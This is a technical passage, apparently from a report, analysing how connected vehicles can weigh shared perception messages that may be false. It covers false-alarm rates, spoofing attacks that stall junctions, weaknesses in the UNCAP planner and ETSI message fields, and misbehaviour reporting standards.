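The vehicle should still treat a doubtful report of a car as a reason to wait, but it should not turn on a doubtful report of an empty lane alone. Even the honest report of an empty lane leaves a 6% risk, so a careful planner would require more evidence before turning.

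One possible rule is to let a low-credibility sender add objects to the scene, but not remove them or declare a lane clear. This protects against hidden cars, but attackers can exploit it by reporting cars that don't exist.

### Two false flags a second

A car that braked at every low-credibility output would be undrivable, even if the credibility test were rarely wrong. Suppose a detector outputs 20 boxes per frame at ten frames a second, or 200 boxes a second. If the test wrongly flags 1% of correct boxes, it produces two false flags a second, or 7,200 an hour.

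The vehicle can wait until the same object has been flagged in three frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 83 minutes. The wait adds two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which the oncoming vehicle travels 2.8 m.

Errors are rarely independent, though, because the same poor view persists from frame to frame. Suppose a flagged box has a 50% chance of being flagged again in the next frame. The two flags a second then form about one run a second, and a quarter of the runs reach three flags, causing a false alarm about every four seconds. The vehicle would have to require longer runs or use a method such as SABER's running total. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary errors in their simulated data were mostly short-lived, which supports accumulating evidence over time.

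The vehicle can also respond only to flags that could affect its planned path. If one box in twenty could affect the turn, false alarms fall from one every four seconds to one every 80 seconds. Liu and colleagues found that most wrong boxes from a single vehicle's detector were more than 50 m away, so many of them would not affect the next manoeuvre. Distant boxes can still affect the turn at the junction, though, because the important car there is 70 m away.

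A map would be a safer basis than reported positions for deciding which bounding boxes to check, since an attacker could shift a car's reported position out of the planned path so that it isn't checked. For a left turn, the vehicle could check every report about the oncoming lane, including reports that the lane is empty.

One false alarm every 80 seconds is 45 an hour. If real attacks occurred once in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be 45,000 false alarms for each attack. The first response to an alarm therefore has to be minor, such as delaying a turn by a second or requesting another view, and emergency braking needs stronger evidence.

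### How caution can stop traffic

An attacker who knows that vehicles wait for cars that may not exist can keep reporting fake ones. The reports need not be convincing, because under the safe rule a vehicle waits even when it doubts the sender.

The ego vehicle can limit this by checking whether the reported cars arrive. A car reported 70 m away at 14 m/s should reach the junction in about five seconds and come into view. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle's sensor data contradicts the sender's report. After three such failures, the ego vehicle could stop waiting for cars reported by that sender, treat the lane as unknown and edge forward.

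Even this limited attack could block a junction. If left-turning vehicles arrive every 12 seconds and each one starts its own check at the front of the queue, the queue keeps growing, because three failures take 15 seconds. The vehicles could avoid this by checking while they queue or by sharing what they have found, but an attacker could also falsify shared accusations.

An attacker can also exploit wide safety margins without faking an object. Two cars 1.8 m wide, centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes, are 1.7 m apart. If the planner adds a margin of two standard deviations to the neighbouring car's position, the ego vehicle can pass when the standard deviation is 0.5 m (a 1.0 m margin) but not when it is 0.9 m (a 1.8 m margin). An attacker who raises the uncertainty could therefore keep the ego vehicle behind a correctly detected car.

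A cap on the margin would also limit justified caution. A time limit suits a junction better because the ego vehicle can use the delay to collect its own evidence.

### Planners that use uncertainty

Some planners already take uncertainty as an input. Bhatt, Siva and colleagues (2025), in *UNCAP*, let vehicles describe what they detect in short text messages with calibrated confidence scores. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, then chooses a manoeuvre. The exchange has four steps:

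1. Every vehicle broadcasts its position and velocity.
2. The ego vehicle selects senders that are within 50 m and moving towards its own goal.
3. For each object, it keeps the highest confidence that any selected vehicle reports. It accepts a report only if the report raises its own confidence.
4. The model uses the merged information to choose an action and gives a confidence for that choice.

In simulated merging and junction scenes, the driving score, which combines progress, rule compliance and comfort, rose from 48.9% without communication to 80.3% with UNCAP. Most of the gain came from combining the vehicles' information by confidence. A version that combined information from every vehicle in the same way scored 78.8%, so choosing senders mainly saved bandwidth, which fell from 89 to 33 kilobytes per run.

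UNCAP's merging rule is reliable only if the most confident observer is honest and well calibrated. Bhatt and colleagues' claim that it makes joint perception at least as good as the best observer depends on this condition. Suppose the ego vehicle has a confidence of 0.25 in an object, an honest neighbour reports 0.71 and a liar reports 0.99. UNCAP scores each report by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its confidence to the ego vehicle's, so the false report scores higher (1.38) than the honest one (1.04). Another vehicle that sees nothing there can't lower the result, because the rule keeps the maximum confidence.

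UNCAP's calibration doesn't solve this. It uses conformal prediction, but sets the error rate separately for each detection from the detector's own scores. The standard guarantee applies to an error rate fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly apply here, even with honest senders.

UNCAP's selection rule also fails at the junction. It requires a sender to be moving towards the ego vehicle's goal, and the second car has stopped, so UNCAP as written would ignore the only vehicle that can see the hidden lane.

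A planner can also respond to uncertainty by keeping the vehicle farther from obstacles. Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, use conformal prediction to draw a circle around each moving obstacle's predicted position. Their planner searches for a path that stays outside all the circles by a fixed margin. The circles are larger when predictions are less accurate, which makes routes longer and can leave the planner with no permitted path.

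The planner saves computing time by estimating each obstacle's collision risk and leaving obstacles with negligible risk out of its constraints. This is reasonable when no one has tampered with the data, but in shared perception an attacker could shift a car's reported position away from the planned path, lowering the car's estimated risk until the planner ignored it.

Yang and colleagues consider one agent with its own sensors and assume that past and future obstacle movements come from the same distribution. Bhatt and colleagues test communicating vehicles, but all of them are honest, and their plans for future work do not include dishonest senders. The earlier study *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* included attacked camera images, but it involved only one car's perception. These results show that uncertainty can improve planning, but not that it does so when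 a sender lies.

### What senders declare about their own data

Message standards already include fields for credibility. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines a message with which vehicles and roadside units share detected objects. The sender fills in all of these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence value | Accuracy of each stated position or motion value, at a 95% confidence level | Yes, for every value sent |
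| Correlations | How errors in different values vary together | No |
| Classification confidence | How likely the object is to belong to the stated class | No |
| Object perception quality | How likely the object is to exist | No |
| Perception region confidence | How likely the sender is to detect objects or free space in an area | Yes, for each area described |

The confidence value is a 95% error bound, not a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, a stated accuracy of 1 m corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.51 m. A tracker that used 1 m as the standard deviation would assume nearly four times the correct variance and give the detection too little weight.

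The region field lets a receiver tell an empty lane from an unseen one, but a dishonest sender can falsify this field too.

The object quality score has a different weakness. ETSI defines it as the weighted average of three ratings between 0 and 15, rounded down. The first rating is a running average of the detector's confidence, and the second is a running average of whether it detected the object in each frame. The third rises by one point for every 100 ms that the sender has known the object.

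With equal weights, an invented car that the sender claims to detect perfectly in every frame starts with a score of 10 and reaches the maximum of 15 after 1.5 seconds. None of the three ratings depends on what other vehicles see, so a persistent lie scores higher over time. In SABER, by contrast, a contradiction counts more heavily against the sender the longer it lasts.

Privacy rules make it harder to keep a record of each sender. Vehicles change their temporary identities so that others can't track them, and ETSI requires them to change all object numbers at the same time and report every object as newly detected. A receiver that stores trust under the old identity then has to start building it again, whether the sender is honest or not.

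ETSI makes it optional for a receiver to check whether a message's contents are valid. According to the specification, manipulated data may be revealed if there are enough independent, honest sources, a condition that agreement-based defences also depend on. The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), also defines a message structure and data elements for describing detected objects.

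### Reporting a false message

A vehicle that detects a false message can report its sender to a central authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. ETSI (2026) requires this misbehaviour report to identify the reporting and reported stations by their temporary identities, include the original message, and name the checks that the message failed. The reporter must also sign the report.

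The specification groups the checks by the kind of evidence. A message may contain impossible values, or it may conflict with the sender's earlier messages, a map, the receiver's own sensor data, or other messages. If the ego vehicle turns safely and then detects a car in the lane that the second car reported as empty, it can attach its own sensor data as evidence.

Reporting won't protect the turn itself. ETSI states that reporting is not a real-time process, and the vehicle doesn't wait for the authority's decision. Each manufacturer decides when a vehicle should send a report, and the specification doesn't cover how the vehicle itself should react.

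Reporting standards also cover false object lists less well than other false messages. The 2026 specification defines detailed report contents for messages about a vehicle's own movement and for hazard warnings, but not for collective perception messages. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) had already covered false collective perception messages in an annex, with an attack model and a list of open issues. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format and describes the system for processing the reports.

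General safety standards treat unintentional errors and attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its perception or decisions are inadequate, but not cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to analyse those threats and manage the risk, without prescribing specific defences. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses safety risks from AI components, including errors in their outputs.

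A 2 m error in a car's reported position could fall under ISO 21448 if sparse laser returns caused it, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if a malicious sender did. The ego vehicle often can't tell which cause is responsible, so its response has to be safe in both cases.

### Shared perception on the road in 2026

Recent documents suggest that shared perception is still moving from specification to trials. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (November 2024) sets out tests to check that products from different makers can exchange shared-perception messages. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (October 2025) classifies possible uses by the type and accuracy of the shared data. Researchers at the US Federal Highway Administration are studying how roadside sensors and vehicles could use SAE's message format to warn of hidden pedestrians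 at junctions with traffic lights.

There seems to be no public count of vehicles that exchange detections in ordinary traffic. The ETSI and SAE messages carry object lists, so false object lists are already a concern. Results on altered feature maps apply mainly to possible future systems.

A slow rollout would also limit the defences, because in the early years a vehicle that receives a low-credibility report will often have no second source to check it against. Suppose ten other vehicles are near the junction and each has a 5% chance of being able to share detections. The probability that at least two can is only about 9%. If each has a 30% chance, the probability rises to 85%, though some of those vehicles might not see the hidden lane.
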